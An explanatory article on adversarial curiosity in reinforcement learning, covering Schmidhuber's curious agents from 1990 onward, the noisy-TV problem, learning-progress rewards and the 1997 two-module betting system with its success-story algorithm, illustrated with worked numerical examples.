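# Learners Rewarded for Surprising Each Other: Adversarial Curiosity and Unsupervised Discovery

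## What does it mean for two learners to be rewarded for surprising each other?

Adversarial curiosity is a group of machine-learning methods in which two learners earn reward by surprising or out-predicting each other. Nobody labels the data, sets a task or marks the answers. The reward comes from inside the system, and researchers hope it will lead the pair to discover regularities, meaning patterns that let a learner predict what it could not before.

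Suppose one learner proposes a short program that adds up the first thousand prime numbers and prints whether the sum is even or odd. It predicts "odd" and the other learner predicts "even". They run the program, it prints "odd", and the second learner loses one unit of reward to the first. The sum of the first n primes is odd whenever n is even, because 2 is the only even prime. Once the second learner has learned this rule, the first can gain nothing more from this program, or from a version with two thousand primes, and needs another program on which the two still disagree. A program that tosses a coin would be a poor replacement, because neither learner can expect to gain by betting on it.

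In 1997, Jürgen Schmidhuber, a computer scientist at the Swiss laboratory IDSIA, designed a system in which two learners are rewarded for surprising each other. *Generative Adversarial Networks are Special Cases of Artificial Curiosity* (2020), his later paper, describes how two modules inside a single agent devise experiments together and bet on the results. An experiment here is a procedure, fixed before it is run, that acts or computes and ends in a checkable result. The winner of each bet gains exactly what the loser loses, which makes the game zero-sum. "Surprise" means only the degree to which a result contradicts a prediction, and different systems measure it differently. The 1997 design followed several simpler curious machines and is easiest to understand through their problems.

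### Reward from outside and from inside

All of these machines use reinforcement learning. A reinforcement learner, or agent, receives observations, takes actions and gets a number called the reward. The learning algorithm adjusts the agent's policy, its rule for choosing actions, to increase the sum of future rewards. Most algorithms discount later rewards, multiplying a reward $k$ steps away by $\gamma^k$, where $\gamma$ is between 0 and 1.

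Usually the reward is external, meaning that the user or the environment sets a goal, such as points in a game, and rewards the agent for reaching it. External reward can be so rare that the agent learns nothing from it. If a maze gives a reward of 1 at the exit and 0 everywhere else, an agent that never finds the exit cannot tell good moves from bad ones. Intrinsic reward is meant to fill this gap. The learning system computes it itself, for example from how wrong its latest prediction was. Schmidhuber (2005), in *Self-Motivated Development Through Rewards for Predictor Errors / Improvements*, writes the total reward as a function of the external and intrinsic rewards, in the simplest case their sum. For a purely curious agent, he sets the external reward to zero.

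To compute such a reward, the agent needs a world model, which predicts the results of the agent's actions. The world model learns from every observation by comparing it with the prediction made one step earlier, so nobody has to supply the right answers. A separate part of the agent, the controller, chooses the actions.

A discovery can be called "interesting" if it reveals a regularity that is new to the learner, meaning one the learner does not know yet but is able to learn. *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation (1990–2010)* (Schmidhuber, 2010) defines regularity in terms of compression. Data contain a regularity if some program much shorter than the data can reproduce them. For example, a thousand alternating zeros and ones contain a regularity, but the results of a thousand coin tosses almost certainly do not. This definition of "interesting" is reasonable, but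 nobody can compute it directly because no general method finds the shortest program for given data. The early curious agents each replaced it with something a computer could measure at every step.

### A controller paid for its model's mistakes

Schmidhuber's first curious agent, from 1990, consisted of two recurrent neural networks, that is, networks with an internal memory. One was the controller and the other was the world model. Say the controller outputs an action $x$, the model predicts the observation $\hat{y}$, and the environment returns $y$. Both networks then learn from the same number, the squared prediction error

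$$e = \lVert \hat{y} - y \rVert^2 .$$

The model changes its weights to make $e$ smaller. The controller receives $e$ as its intrinsic reward and learns to make it larger.

So the 1990 agent already contained two learners in a zero-sum game. When it works, it goes through a cycle. The controller finds a sequence of actions whose results the model predicts badly, and repeats it. The model trains on those results and improves. The reward fades, which Schmidhuber calls boredom, and the controller moves on to something the model still gets wrong. (Schmidhuber argues in a 2020 survey that generative adversarial networks, which learn to produce realistic images, are a special case of this game.) The roles are unequal, though, because the controller only acts and the model only predicts.

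The scheme assumes that a high error means the model is about to improve, which Schmidhuber later called optimistic. Suppose the environment returns $y = f(x) + \varepsilon$, where $f$ is a fixed rule and $\varepsilon$ is random noise with variance $\sigma^2$. A model that has learned $f$ perfectly still has an expected squared error of $\sigma^2$. Where there is no noise, the error falls to zero. So once the model has learned everything it can, the controller earns the most reward by finding the noisiest spot in the environment and staying there. The standard example is a television showing white noise, and researchers call this the noisy-TV problem. Improving the controller doesn't solve it, because a better reinforcement learner will find the television sooner. A deterministic process can also trap the controller if it is too complicated for the model, because the reward is the same whether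 the errors come from chance or from the model's own limits.

Schmidhuber (2008), in *Driven by Compression Progress*, compares the noisy screen with a dark room. The agent soon learns to predict everything in the dark room but can predict nothing on the screen, which makes the screen highly surprising by Claude Shannon's usual measure from information theory. Schmidhuber rejects that measure for curious agents and considers both places boring, because the agent's model can't improve in either.

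### Paying for progress

The first repair came in 1991. Schmidhuber (1991), in *Curious Model-Building Control Systems*, proposed to reward the controller for the change in the model's error and no longer for the error itself. His agent has an additional confidence network, which estimates how large the world model's error will be for a given input. After each observation the world model and the confidence network both learn, and the reward is the difference this makes to the estimate:

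$$r_t = \hat{e}_{\text{before}} - \hat{e}_{\text{after}} .$$

The controller maximizes the expected discounted sum $\sum_t \gamma^{\,t-t_0}\, r_t$ from the present step $t_0$ onwards. The reward $r_t$ is now known as learning progress. In front of a noisy television, the error stays high with no downward trend, and the estimate fluctuates. The 1991 formula counts positive and negative changes alike, so they cancel over time. A situation that the model already knows also yields no reward.

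Learning progress can also guide an agent to places it has never visited. Schmidhuber gives the example of a world where every red box contains a new, easily learnable pattern and every blue box contains white noise. The controller only has to learn to open the next unopened red box.

The 1991 paper's experiment placed an agent in a small two-dimensional world of 100 states, whose reactions were partly random and partly deterministic. On the deterministic reactions, the model's summed squared error fell up to ten times faster than with random search, because the curious agent soon concentrated on states where its model could still improve. Random search is a weak baseline and the tenfold speedup was the best case, but the result is what we would expect from the argument.

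A second repair measures how far the model's beliefs move. Storck, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber (1995), in *Reinforcement Driven Information Acquisition in Non-Deterministic Environments*, gave their agent a table of counts. For each action in each state, the agent records how often each possible next state followed, and the relative frequencies serve as its estimated probabilities. Call these estimates $p_k$ before a new observation and $p'_k$ after it. The information gain is then

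$$D = \sum_k p'_k \ln \frac{p'_k}{p_k},$$

the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution lies from another. (Terms in which either estimate is zero count as zero.) The agent receives $D$ as its reward.

Suppose an agent has tried an action ten times and seen each of its two possible results five times. An eleventh trial moves the estimates from 1/2 and 1/2 to 6/11 and 5/11, and the gain is about 0.004. After a hundred evenly split trials, one more trial gains about 0.00005. The agent is therefore rewarded for tossing a fair coin until it knows the odds, and then the reward runs out. An action that always leads to the same result earns nothing under this formula. This differs from the 1991 idea as people usually summarize it. The 1995 agent first seeks out random processes, because they have probabilities to estimate, and leaves once it has estimated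 them.

The test environments fit this description. In the larger one, 99 of the 100 states react deterministically to each of 100 actions, and the last state sends the agent anywhere with equal probability, so nearly everything there is to learn is in that state. The curious agent needed 26 million steps to bring the entropy of its model (the total uncertainty in the estimated probabilities) to 459, out of a true value of about 460.5, while random search needed 1.6 billion. In the smaller environment, which has ten states, the curious agent did worse at first because it had not yet found out where learning was possible. After 1,024 steps, its model's total divergence from the true probabilities was 67.73, against 2.97 for the random searcher. By 16,384 steps the curious agent was ahead, at 2.44 against 4.11.

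Schmidhuber's later surveys describe the 1995 reward as the Kullback–Leibler divergence, but the published tables were produced with the two simpler measures that worked best in practice, the change in entropy and the summed absolute change in the probabilities. Storck and colleagues expected the choice of measure to matter little. They also note that curiosity sped up the pursuit of an external goal in one environment and slowed it in another.

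### One known region, one random, one learnable

A toy example shows the difference between noise and learnable structure. In cybertronai's *curiosity-three-regions*, a 2026 reconstruction of the learning-progress idea, an agent chooses at each step which of three regions to visit. It sees a context, in effect a numbered slot, and its model predicts that slot's value. The known region has four slots with fixed values, which the model memorizes almost at once. The random region draws a new value on every visit. The learnable region has 128 slots with fixed values, so there is a lot to learn and all of it stays true. One run of 5,000 steps went as follows.

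| Region | Slots | Visits | Share | Squared error over the last 200 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known | 4, fixed values | 1,193 | 24% | 0.00 |
| Random | 8, new value each visit | 1,665 | 33% | 0.26 |
| Learnable | 128, fixed values | 2,142 | 43% | 0.77 |

In all 10 runs, each with a different random seed, the learnable region came first, the random region second and the known region third. Visits to the learnable region ranged from 2,130 to 2,353.

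A third of the visits still went to pure noise, which is more than the theory seems to allow. The explanation lies in how the program computes curiosity. It takes the mean error over one window of 50 visits, subtracts the mean error over the next 50, and sets the result to zero if it is negative:

$$c = \max(0,\ \bar{e}_{\text{earlier}} - \bar{e}_{\text{later}}).$$

In the random region the true average error never changes, but the average over any 50 visits is a little too high or too low by chance. Half the time the error therefore seems to have fallen, and the agent collects a reward. When the error seems to have risen, clipping replaces the penalty with zero, so nothing offsets the rewards and the average reward is positive, about 0.04 according to cybertronai. The agent chooses each region with probability proportional to $e^{30c}$, where $c$ is its curiosity about that region. When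 curiosity about the random region is 0.04, the agent is about 3.3 times as likely to choose it as a region with zero curiosity. When curiosity about all three regions is near zero, the choice is nearly even, which explains most of the visits to the known region.

The 1991 formula keeps the signs of the changes. The same paper also describes a variant that uses absolute values, but it takes them only after a network has learned the average change in the model's output. Averaging first cancels most of the noise, which helps the curiosity reward resist it.

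The example is also a weaker test of learning progress than its tidy ordering suggests. The error in the learnable region started near 5 and was still above the noise level when the run ended, so a controller rewarded for raw error, as in 1990, would also have gone there first. The two rewards would differ in effect only after the agent had learned that region, when raw error would send it to the noise permanently. The clipped version would probably favor the noise too, though less strongly, and cybertronai lists the run length at which the ordering no longer holds as an open question.

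This is a reconstruction, not the 1991 experiment itself, which used the world of 100 states. cybertronai could not retrieve the full technical report from that year and worked from an abstract and later retrospectives. The reconstruction uses a lookup table instead of neural networks, has no confidence network, and lets the agent jump straight to any region it chooses.

### The television in the maze

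The noisy television was a thought experiment until Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) built one in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*. Their study covers 54 simulated environments, 48 of them Atari video games, and rewards agents for prediction error much as the 1990 system did. Its first results favored this simple reward. Curious agents earned more points than randomly acting ones in 70 or 75 percent of the Atari games, depending on how the model encoded the images, even though they never received the game score during training. Burda and colleagues suggest that this is because game designers place new things where they want players to go.

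The experimenters saw no sign of the noise trap in these games, so they created one in a three-dimensional maze of nine rooms. The agent starts in the room farthest from the goal, can move forward, turn left or right by 15 degrees or do nothing, and receives an external reward of 1 for reaching the goal. Agents with only the external reward never found the goal in any trial. With prediction error added as intrinsic reward, they typically learned to reach it every time. The experimenters then added a television to the maze and gave the agent an extra action that switched it to a random channel. Learning slowed drastically, though some agents still learned to reach the goal reliably with enough training. The paper shows the slowdown in learning curves but gives no figure for the delay. Because the agent could change the channel, it could keep producing surprise without learning anything about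 the maze.

Burda and colleagues also state the problem in terms of probability. If the reward is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to what happened, then even with a perfect model the expected reward equals the entropy of the outcome, so the agent goes where the entropy is highest.

More recent tests also find that noise attracts curious agents, though it does less harm in some settings. *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025) places a number in one room of a four-room maze and changes it at random on every step. An agent with a novelty bonus, based on how badly it predicts the output of a fixed random network, spent two to four times as much of its time in that room as an agent that simply learned to reach a given goal. But its success rate fell by only about 11 percent, against about 8 percent for the other agent. The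 noise was mild because the number had a small range. This type of bonus can also wear off once the agent has seen most of the values, whereas a model that must predict the next value will always make errors.

The 1991 approach of rewarding learning progress did not solve the problem of noise, partly because progress is hard to measure in a large neural network whose errors fluctuate anyway. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) still calls robust exploration in the presence of such noise an open problem. It describes how slow convergence lets noise dominate early exploration and proposes a new way of monitoring learning progress. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026), which rewards cumulative improvement in prediction error, includes both the original error reward and the 1991 progress reward among its baselines. Its test world is a grid of 30 by 30 cells. In one half, every cell shows a fixed pattern of 200 black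 or white pixels. In the other half, each pixel is random, with equal odds of black or white. A model can do no better than predict 0.5 for each, which leaves an error of $0.5\sqrt{200} \approx 7.07$ however long it trains. The score counts only the learnable half, so watching the noise does not improve an agent's score.

### Asking about less than everything

Better rewards left two other limits in place. One was that the earlier systems predicted the whole next input. The 1990 and 1991 models predicted the incoming sensory values, and the 1995 model predicted which state would come next. In a rich environment, most of those details are unpredictable or would take too much computation to learn, even when something simpler about the scene is easy to predict. A model watching a tree in the wind through a camera can never forecast every leaf, but it can be quite sure that the tree will still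 be there. Burda and colleagues found that curiosity based on predicting raw pixels did badly in every environment where they compared methods, probably because small irrelevant details dominated the errors. Prediction worked better after another network had reduced each image to a shorter list of features.

The other limit is that those features came from the designers' choice of network, so the agent could choose where to look but not what to ask. In the prime-number program described earlier, a model that must predict the full sum has to produce 3,682,913, and will usually be wrong. A learner that only has to predict whether the sum is odd can be right every time after discovering one simple rule. Neither the 1991 nor the 1995 agent could ask the second question instead of the first. The decimal expansion of π, which Schmidhuber uses against the 1995 approach, is a harder case. A learner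 that counts how often digits follow one another will do no better than guessing, although a very short program computes every digit. To find that kind of regularity, a system has to be able to construct and run programs.

The 1997 design gave its learners a programming language in which they could write both a procedure for acting on the world and a computation that reduced what happened to a single answer. A bet between the learners replaced the earlier measure of novelty.

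## How did the 1997 betting system work?

Schmidhuber first described the betting system in a technical report, *What's Interesting?* (1997). He returned to it in a congress paper, *Artificial curiosity based on discovering novel algorithmic predictability through coevolution* (1999), and in a book chapter, *Exploring the Predictable* (2002). In the chapter, the agent writes programs that control what it does in the world, turn the events that follow into internal representations, and predict representations from earlier ones. An internal representation can be as simple as one number in a storage cell.

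The agent has two modules, which Schmidhuber calls the left brain and the right brain, or Left and Right for short. In outline, the system repeats these steps:

1. Left and Right jointly draw a program, one instruction at a time.
2. Each module predicts the program's result.
3. If the predictions differ and both modules accept the experiment, the agent runs the program and checks the result.
4. The module with the wrong prediction pays the other.
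5. The loser learns what the winner knew, in the simplest version by becoming a copy of it.
6. At intervals, the success-story algorithm reviews the changes that the modules have made to themselves. It undoes a change if the rate of reward has not risen since.

### Two tables of probabilities

Each module is a set of adjustable probabilities for choosing instructions, called its policy, rather than a neural network. *Shifting Inductive Bias with Success-Story Algorithm, Adaptive Levin Search, and Incremental Self-Improvement* (Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering, 1997) describes a related learner that generates programs from such probabilities. Each position in a program has its own probability distribution over the available instructions, and the learner draws an instruction for each position in turn. The probability of the whole program is the product of the probabilities of its instructions.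 With nine equally likely instructions, any particular sequence of four has a probability of $1/9^4$, or one in 6,561. Raising the probability of an instruction at one position makes every program with that instruction in that position more likely.

In the betting system, both modules influence each draw. The first programs are random, and the modules then shift the probabilities through what they learn. Schmidhuber gives no formula for the joint draw in his 2020 survey, but the 2002 chapter's abstract adds that each module can essentially veto an experiment it considers unprofitable. One simple rule with this property multiplies the two modules' probabilities for each instruction and rescales the products so that they add up to 1:

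$$P(i) = \frac{L_i\,R_i}{\sum_k L_k\,R_k}.$$

Suppose there are only three instructions, Left mostly wants to move and Right mostly wants to jump to another line of the program.

| Instruction | Left | Right | Rescaled product | Plain average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.35 |
| Add | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.43 | 0.30 |
| Jump | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.29 | 0.35 |

Under the product rule, the most likely instruction is the one that neither module ranks first but to which both give a reasonable probability. If Right now lowers its probability for "move" to 0.001 and adds the difference to "jump", the joint probability of "move" drops below half a percent. Under the plain average, Left could still force the move on Right 30 percent of the time, so giving each module a veto requires something like multiplication.

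The veto is probably not absolute, though. Schmidhuber and colleagues point out that a learner of this kind must keep all its instruction probabilities above zero, or it could permanently lose the ability to carry out some instructions, including those it uses to learn.

### What the programs can do

An unsigned online summary of the 2002 chapter, also titled *exploring the predictable*, describes the kinds of instruction available. Some read the current input or act on the environment. Others write to numbered cells of an internal memory, do arithmetic, or jump to another line if a condition holds. With conditional jumps and enough memory, such a language can express any computation a computer can carry out. The remaining, more unusual instructions let the modules place bets and change their own probabilities.

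A short program can capture a regularity that a learner reacting to one observation at a time would miss. Schmidhuber and colleagues showed this in a maze of 39 by 38 squares, 952 of them free, using a single program-writing learner and no betting. The agent could sense only whether the squares ahead, to the left and to the right were free, so hundreds of places looked the same to it. The shortest path to the goal took 127 steps. After about 97 million steps of search, the learner found a program of four instructions that follows this path. The agent walks to the fifth opening on its left, turns left, and does this six times in total.

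The program works because the agent's place in the loop serves as a memory. Two squares that look identical can require different actions, depending on how many openings the agent has already passed. Random search and two versions of Q-learning, a standard reinforcement-learning method, had not solved the maze after a billion steps in five simulations. The comparison was not quite even, since random search could not use the jump instruction on which the solution depends. A third version of Q-learning, which could tell all 952 squares apart, needed only about 695,000 steps on average. Writing programs helped the agent cope with poor information, but this advantage depended on the maze having a short solution.

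The betting system uses such programs to pose questions as well as to act. Each bet compares two stored values, so the same betting instruction can cover several cases. The agent may compute a number and then check whether a later input matches it, which is prediction. It may store an input first and then look for a computation that reproduces it, which is closer to explanation. It may compute a desired input and then act to bring it about, as in planning. Both values may also be computed internally, as with the program that adds up prime numbers and checks whether the sum is odd. One of the values can be a drastic summary, such as the number of buses that passed a camera in a minute.

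In most reinforcement learners, a fixed algorithm outside the policy adjusts the policy after every step or trial. In the 1997 system, the programs themselves can contain instructions that change the policy, so "raise the probability of instruction 4 at position 12" can appear next to "move forward". Like any other instruction, it takes time to run, and its own probability can go up or down. A module can therefore come to change itself more often after some events than after others, which Schmidhuber describes as learning when and what to learn.

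### Betting, paying and copying

Before the result is known, both modules can use a betting instruction to commit to an answer. If they give the same answer, the program gives neither any intrinsic reward. If the answers differ and both modules accept the experiment, the agent runs it. The winner receives the stake $b$, a real number such as 1.0, and the loser receives $-b$. "Surprise" in this system means a lost bet, and its size is the stake, no matter how improbable the result was according to the loser's table.

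A bet is a coarser measure than those the earlier agents used, because it shows only who was right. But the designers no longer have to choose a measure of error that suits pixels, sums and counts of buses equally well.

Schmidhuber also describes a small negative reward for both modules at every computational step. Let this cost be $c$ and let the program take $n$ steps. A module that gives its own answer a probability $p$ of being right then expects to earn

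$$b(2p-1) - cn,$$

which is positive only if $p > \tfrac{1}{2} + \tfrac{cn}{2b}$. With a stake of 1 and a cost of 0.01, a program of 18 steps is worth betting on only above 59 percent confidence. A program of 100 steps can't earn anything even for a module that is certain to win. The cost thus favors short experiments, and a module has reason to try longer ones only when it can raise the stake or when the short ones no longer pay. (Strictly speaking, only the bets are zero-sum. Once both modules pay for each step, their total reward is negative.)

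After the payment, the loser should learn from its mistake so that the winner cannot profit from the same program again. Schmidhuber's accounts differ on how this happens. His 2002 abstract leaves the method open, with copying the winner onto the loser as a simple example. In the online summary, the system copies the winner's sequence of self-modifications, so both modules have the same knowledge about the program. In the 2020 survey, there is no copying step, and the loser only has an incentive to learn something new about the world. It must find the right change through its own self-changing instructions.

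The choice matters because the modules can learn different things. Suppose Left has learned the length of a corridor and Right has learned which of two keys opens a door. Left wins a bet about the corridor, and the system copies all of Left onto Right. Both modules now have the corridor's length, but Right's correct information about the key is lost. Copying only the changes behind the winning bet would lose less, but it is harder to do cleanly because a program's probability depends on many entries of the table at once. Learning without any copying keeps the modules different but lets the winner collect rewards from the same discovery for longer.

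Schmidhuber wrote in 2020 that the two modules could be trained with other learning algorithms and could also be recurrent neural networks. Researchers built a recurrent version in 2022. Schmidhuber thought PowerPlay, his 2011 framework, was better at handling catastrophic forgetting, in which new learning overwrites old skills.

### One bet from start to finish

For example, the question might be whether storage cell 15 will hold 5 when a program stops. The agent stands at the west end of a corridor six squares long, facing east. Left and Right have drawn a program that writes 0 into cell 15 and then repeats three instructions: move forward, add 1 to cell 15, and jump back if the next square is free. When the agent reaches the wall, the program executes a special stop instruction and compares cell 15 with 5. The run takes 18 steps: one to clear the cell, fifteen in the loop, one to stop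 and one to compare.

Left's table gives a probability of 0.9 to betting "yes", and Right's table gives 0.8 to betting "no". Left draws "yes", Right draws "no", and both accept the experiment with a stake of 1. The agent walks five squares and stops, and cell 15 holds 5. Left receives 1 and Right loses 1. Each step deducts 0.01 from both modules, so Left ends with 0.82 and Right with −1.18.

Left bets on "yes" and Right on "no" in 72 percent of runs, and the reverse happens in 2 percent. If nothing changed, Left would keep gaining an average of 0.70 per run from bets, or 0.52 after subtracting the step cost.

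Now the system copies Left onto Right, so both modules bet "yes" with a probability of 0.9. They still disagree by chance in 18 percent of runs, but each is equally likely to be right. The expected gain from betting is therefore zero for both, and the step penalty lowers it to −0.18. The program has become boring in the sense that both modules now do better on average by avoiding it. Their disagreements become rarer only later, if the modules push the probability of "yes" towards 1.

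So copying immediately makes this program unprofitable, and a new profitable one requires one module to change in a way that the other does not. It may discover, for example, that the agent always returns to the west end if it turns around at the wall and walks the number of steps stored in cell 15. That program can build on the first by using the number it computed. Schmidhuber expects such reuse to produce a hierarchy of increasingly complex experiments, although the penalty for each step still favors the simplest experiments that can produce a surprise.

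### Keeping only the changes that pay

The modules change themselves with programs that start out random, so many of the changes will do harm. The success-story algorithm (SSA) selects which ones to keep. An agent lives only once, so its life with a change can't be compared to a life without it. A change made at step 100 can also affect everything the agent does afterwards, including how it learns. Schmidhuber and colleagues therefore judge a change by one number, the average reward per unit of time since it took place.

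The bookkeeping uses a stack, a list to which the learner adds and from which it removes only at the top. Before an instruction changes any probabilities, the learner saves the old values on the stack. At each review, SSA also adds a checkpoint, consisting of the current time and the total reward up to then. At the next review, call the current time $t$, the most recent checkpoint $t'$ and the one below it $t''$, which is the beginning of the agent's life if there is no other. With $R(t)$ as the total reward up to time $t$, the test is

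$$\frac{R(t)-R(t')}{t-t'} > \frac{R(t)-R(t'')}{t-t''}.$$

If reward has come in faster since the latest checkpoint, $t'$, than since the one before it, SSA keeps all changes and adds a new checkpoint. Otherwise, it restores the probabilities to their values at $t'$, removes that checkpoint and tests the previous one. It continues until a checkpoint passes or none is left.

Say Left has won a net 2 units by step 100, 6 by step 200 and 7 by step 300. It makes change A after the first review and change B after the second.

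| Review at step | Total reward | Test | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2 | No checkpoint to test | Checkpoint added, then change A |
| 200 | 6 | 4/100 = 0.040 > 6/200 = 0.030 | A stays, then change B |
| 300 | 7 | 1/100 = 0.010 < 5/200 = 0.025 | SSA undoes B |
| 300, one level down | 7 | 5/200 = 0.025 > 7/300 ≈ 0.023 | A stays |

Change A barely passed the last test. A change's average includes all the reward that follows it, so A's average included the poor stretch after B. If Left had earned nothing between steps 200 and 300, both sides of the final test would have been 0.02, and A would have been removed too, because the test requires a strict increase. Later rewards can also save a change that brings none itself, if it makes later, rewarding changes possible and the reward arrives before a review removes it.

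After every review, each surviving checkpoint has a higher reward per unit of time, measured from that checkpoint to the present, than the one before it. This "success story" holds by construction, but it describes only the past. SSA relies on the assumption that what has worked so far will keep working, and a later review makes corrections if it doesn't. Schmidhuber and colleagues state that the algorithm does not guarantee finding the best policy or raising the reward in every fixed interval, and they can't predict how fast it will improve.

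SSA needs few assumptions. Proofs for many reinforcement-learning methods rely on the Markov assumption, which holds that the current observation contains everything relevant to the future. SSA does not need this assumption because it only adds up reward and time. Schmidhuber (2010) contrasts the betting system with his earlier curious agents on this point, since those relied on traditional reinforcement learning.

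In the example, Right's totals at the same three moments are −2, −6 and −7. If SSA tests Right on its own winnings, Right's first change fails at step 200, because its reward per step since the change is −0.040, against −0.030 over its whole life. Its second change passes at step 300, because it has lost only 0.010 per step since that change, against 0.023 over its whole life. Left had the opposite results, keeping its first change and losing its second. Each module wins what the other loses, so whenever they compare the same stretches of time, their tests give opposite results. A module can therefore keep a change because it improved or merely because its opponent got worse.

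The other consequence is that the step cost $c$ drops out of SSA's test if SSA counts time in the same steps that incur the cost, because it lowers both sides by exactly $c$. SSA still favors short experiments because it divides reward by time. Winning 1 unit in 18 steps raises the average reward ten times as much as winning it in 180. For a module that keeps losing, the same division favors longer experiments, which spread the loss over more steps. A step cost has more effect with a learning algorithm that compares experiments by their total reward.

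### A test of the success-story algorithm on its own

Schmidhuber and colleagues tested SSA separately, with one learner, external reward and no bets. The world was a maze of 23 by 23 squares with seven goals at increasing distances from the start. The learner first had to find four of the goals in order, and the task added a more distant goal after every ten rounds until it included all seven. Each goal brought a reward of 1 divided by the length of the path, so shorter paths earned more.

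The learner used Levin search to find programs. This method gives more running time to programs with a higher probability and keeps raising the time limit until one of them works. After each success, a simple rule raised the probabilities of the instructions in the successful program. This helps if the next goal needs a similar program, but can hurt if it doesn't. The experimenters ran the learner with and without SSA, and tuned the learning rate (the size of each probability change) separately for each version.

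When the probabilities carried over from one set of goals to the next, the learner needed 873,000 steps in total with SSA and 1.82 million without it. When the experimenters reset the probabilities at each new set, it needed 1.05 million steps with SSA and 1.67 million without it. SSA therefore helped more where old habits had more time to build up. At the end of the runs without resets, the learner with SSA still had 63 changes to its probabilities in force, compared with 996 for the learner that never undid any changes.

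The difference in reliability may matter more than the difference in speed. With SSA, the learner solved all the tasks within 100 million steps at every learning rate from 0.01 to 0.95. Without SSA and without resets, only small learning rates worked. Because a learner with SSA can undo its mistakes, it can tolerate larger ones, which is useful when nobody knows the right learning rate in advance.

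In one episode, the shortest program for the fifth goal and the best program for the sixth differed only in their last instruction. Learning the fifth goal's program had made its last instruction so probable that the learner rarely tried anything else in that position. As time passed without reward, the average reward since the latest changes fell. SSA then undid changes until its test held again, which made the jump instruction needed for the sixth goal more likely. The learner had not yet found the sixth goal, so the lack of reward was the only sign that changes needed undoing.

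These results support SSA as a safeguard for a learner that changes its own probabilities. They are weaker evidence for using it in the betting system, where the opponent changes too. In the maze, a long period without reward meant that the learner's habits no longer suited the task. In a betting game, it can also mean that the two modules have learned the same things, in which case undoing that learning would be a mistake.

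### What happened in the simulations

Schmidhuber tested the two betting modules in small simulations, some with only intrinsic reward and others with external reward as well. According to the online summary, betting became the modules' main instruction when there was no external reward, as one would expect when bets are the only source of reward. Early on, surprises were few and one module stayed ahead for long periods. Later, the modules surprised each other often, and each won some bets and lost others.

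The summary concludes that both modules had improved a lot. The pattern is consistent with that, but it could have other causes. The number of surprises also rises if the modules merely learn to bet more often. And if the system copies the winner onto the loser after each bet, the two start the next round with equal knowledge, so the lead should switch between them frequently whether or not their discoveries become deeper. Counting won bets cannot distinguish these explanations. It would have been more informative to list the regularities that the modules could predict at the start and at the end, or to test both final modules against copies saved early in the run.

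In runs with external reward, the modules started with no knowledge and explored while betting against each other. Once they had learned where the external rewards were and how to reach them, they switched to collecting them. The curious system usually did better than conventional ones, but where external rewards were strong, it did only as well or worse in the long run.

This result makes sense because the bets are zero-sum, so they can never raise the pair's total reward. Betting helps the agent reach an external goal only through what the modules learn while doing it. That knowledge is most useful before the agent knows where the rewards are. After that, betting takes up steps the agent could use to collect rewards, and it loses more when the rewards are large.

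Curiosity seems to have helped, but it is unclear how much. In the 2002 abstract, Schmidhuber claims only that the simulations include "an example" in which surprise of this kind speeds up external reward. The online summary doesn't give the size of the world, the length of the runs or the factor of the speedup, and it describes the usefulness of curiosity as varying from case to case. One favorable example in a small simulation shows that the bets can lead to useful knowledge, but not how often they do, or whether the gain came from the bets themselves or from the additional exploration that any intrinsic reward would have caused. An experimenter could separate the two by giving the same program-writing agent a different intrinsic reward, such as learning progress, and comparing the results.

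## Why must both learners agree on an experiment before it is run?

Zero-sum rewards alone do not keep a curious agent away from noise. The 1990 agent's controller gained exactly what its world model lost, yet its reward was still highest in front of the noisy television. The controller made no predictions, so it could never be wrong, and the world model could not refuse an experiment. In the 1997 design, each module must bet on a prediction, and either can veto the experiment. In his 2008 paper, Schmidhuber describes predicting and agreeing as a single act, in which a module accepts a bet by making a contrary prediction and otherwise rejects it.

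Schmidhuber expects the modules to lose interest in results that both predict reliably and in results that neither can predict yet. He argues this from the incentives and reports no separate test of it. His descriptions of the bet focus on noise, which is only one way to cheat. Cheating here means earning the reward for surprise without revealing a regularity that the other learner could learn. A learner might also change the test afterwards, steer the agent, use a secret or collude with its opponent. One has to infer from the rules of the game what agreement prevents in these cases.

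### When a bet is worth taking

If a learner stakes 1 and the run deducts a total of $c$ from its reward, a learner that assigns probability $p$ to its own answer expects to earn $2p - 1 - c$, so it should bet only if $p$ is above $(1+c)/2$. The two learners bet on opposite answers, so for both to agree to the experiment, each must be this confident in its own answer.

If both learners know that a coin is fair, each gives its side a probability of 0.5 and expects $-c$, so both veto the toss. If both know that the coin lands heads 70 percent of the time, one learner would bet on heads and expect $0.4 - c$, but the other would have to take tails and expect $-0.4 - c$, so it vetoes the toss. The learners therefore never bet on a random outcome when both know the odds, however unpredictable it is.

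In the corridor example, Left bet "yes" in 90 percent of runs and Right bet "no" in 80 percent. Suppose these percentages are also the probabilities they assign to those answers. Left then expects to gain $0.8 - c$ and Right expects $0.6 - c$, where $c$ is the cost to each learner. If $c$ is 0.1, both accept the bet and expect to gain 1.2 between them, but their payments to each other cancel and together they are certain to lose 0.2. At least one of them must be overconfident. If the answer really is "yes" in 90 percent of runs, Right loses an average of 0.9 per run where it expected to gain 0.5, and it can use that difference to correct its belief. In general, if Left gives "yes" probability $a$ and Right gives it probability $b$, their expected gains add up to $2(a - b - c)$, while the true total is always $-2c$, so the bet looks worthwhile to both only because they disagree.

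The agreement requirement depends on what the learners believe, so it excludes noise only if they recognize it as noise. Two learners that each see a different pattern in a series of coin tosses would agree to bet against each other. *Exploring the Predictable* treats making a prediction as a sign of confidence and concludes that white noise is excluded automatically, but a learner can be wrongly confident that it can predict noise.

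The 1997 modules also don't calculate $p$. They only adjust how often they bet, so they would have to learn from their losses to avoid the coin. This could take a long time, even though coin tosses bring no average profit from the first bet on. If each toss carries a penalty of 0.05, the average loss is small compared with wins and losses of 1, and it takes about 1,600 bets before the average loss is twice its standard error.

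### Fixing the test and the actions in advance

Suppose Left bets that storage cell 15 will hold 5 when the program stops, but it holds 4. If Left could then change the question to whether the cell would hold at least 4, it could win this bet, and any other bet in the same way. Agreeing beforehand prevents this because the comparison is part of the program that both modules accepted.

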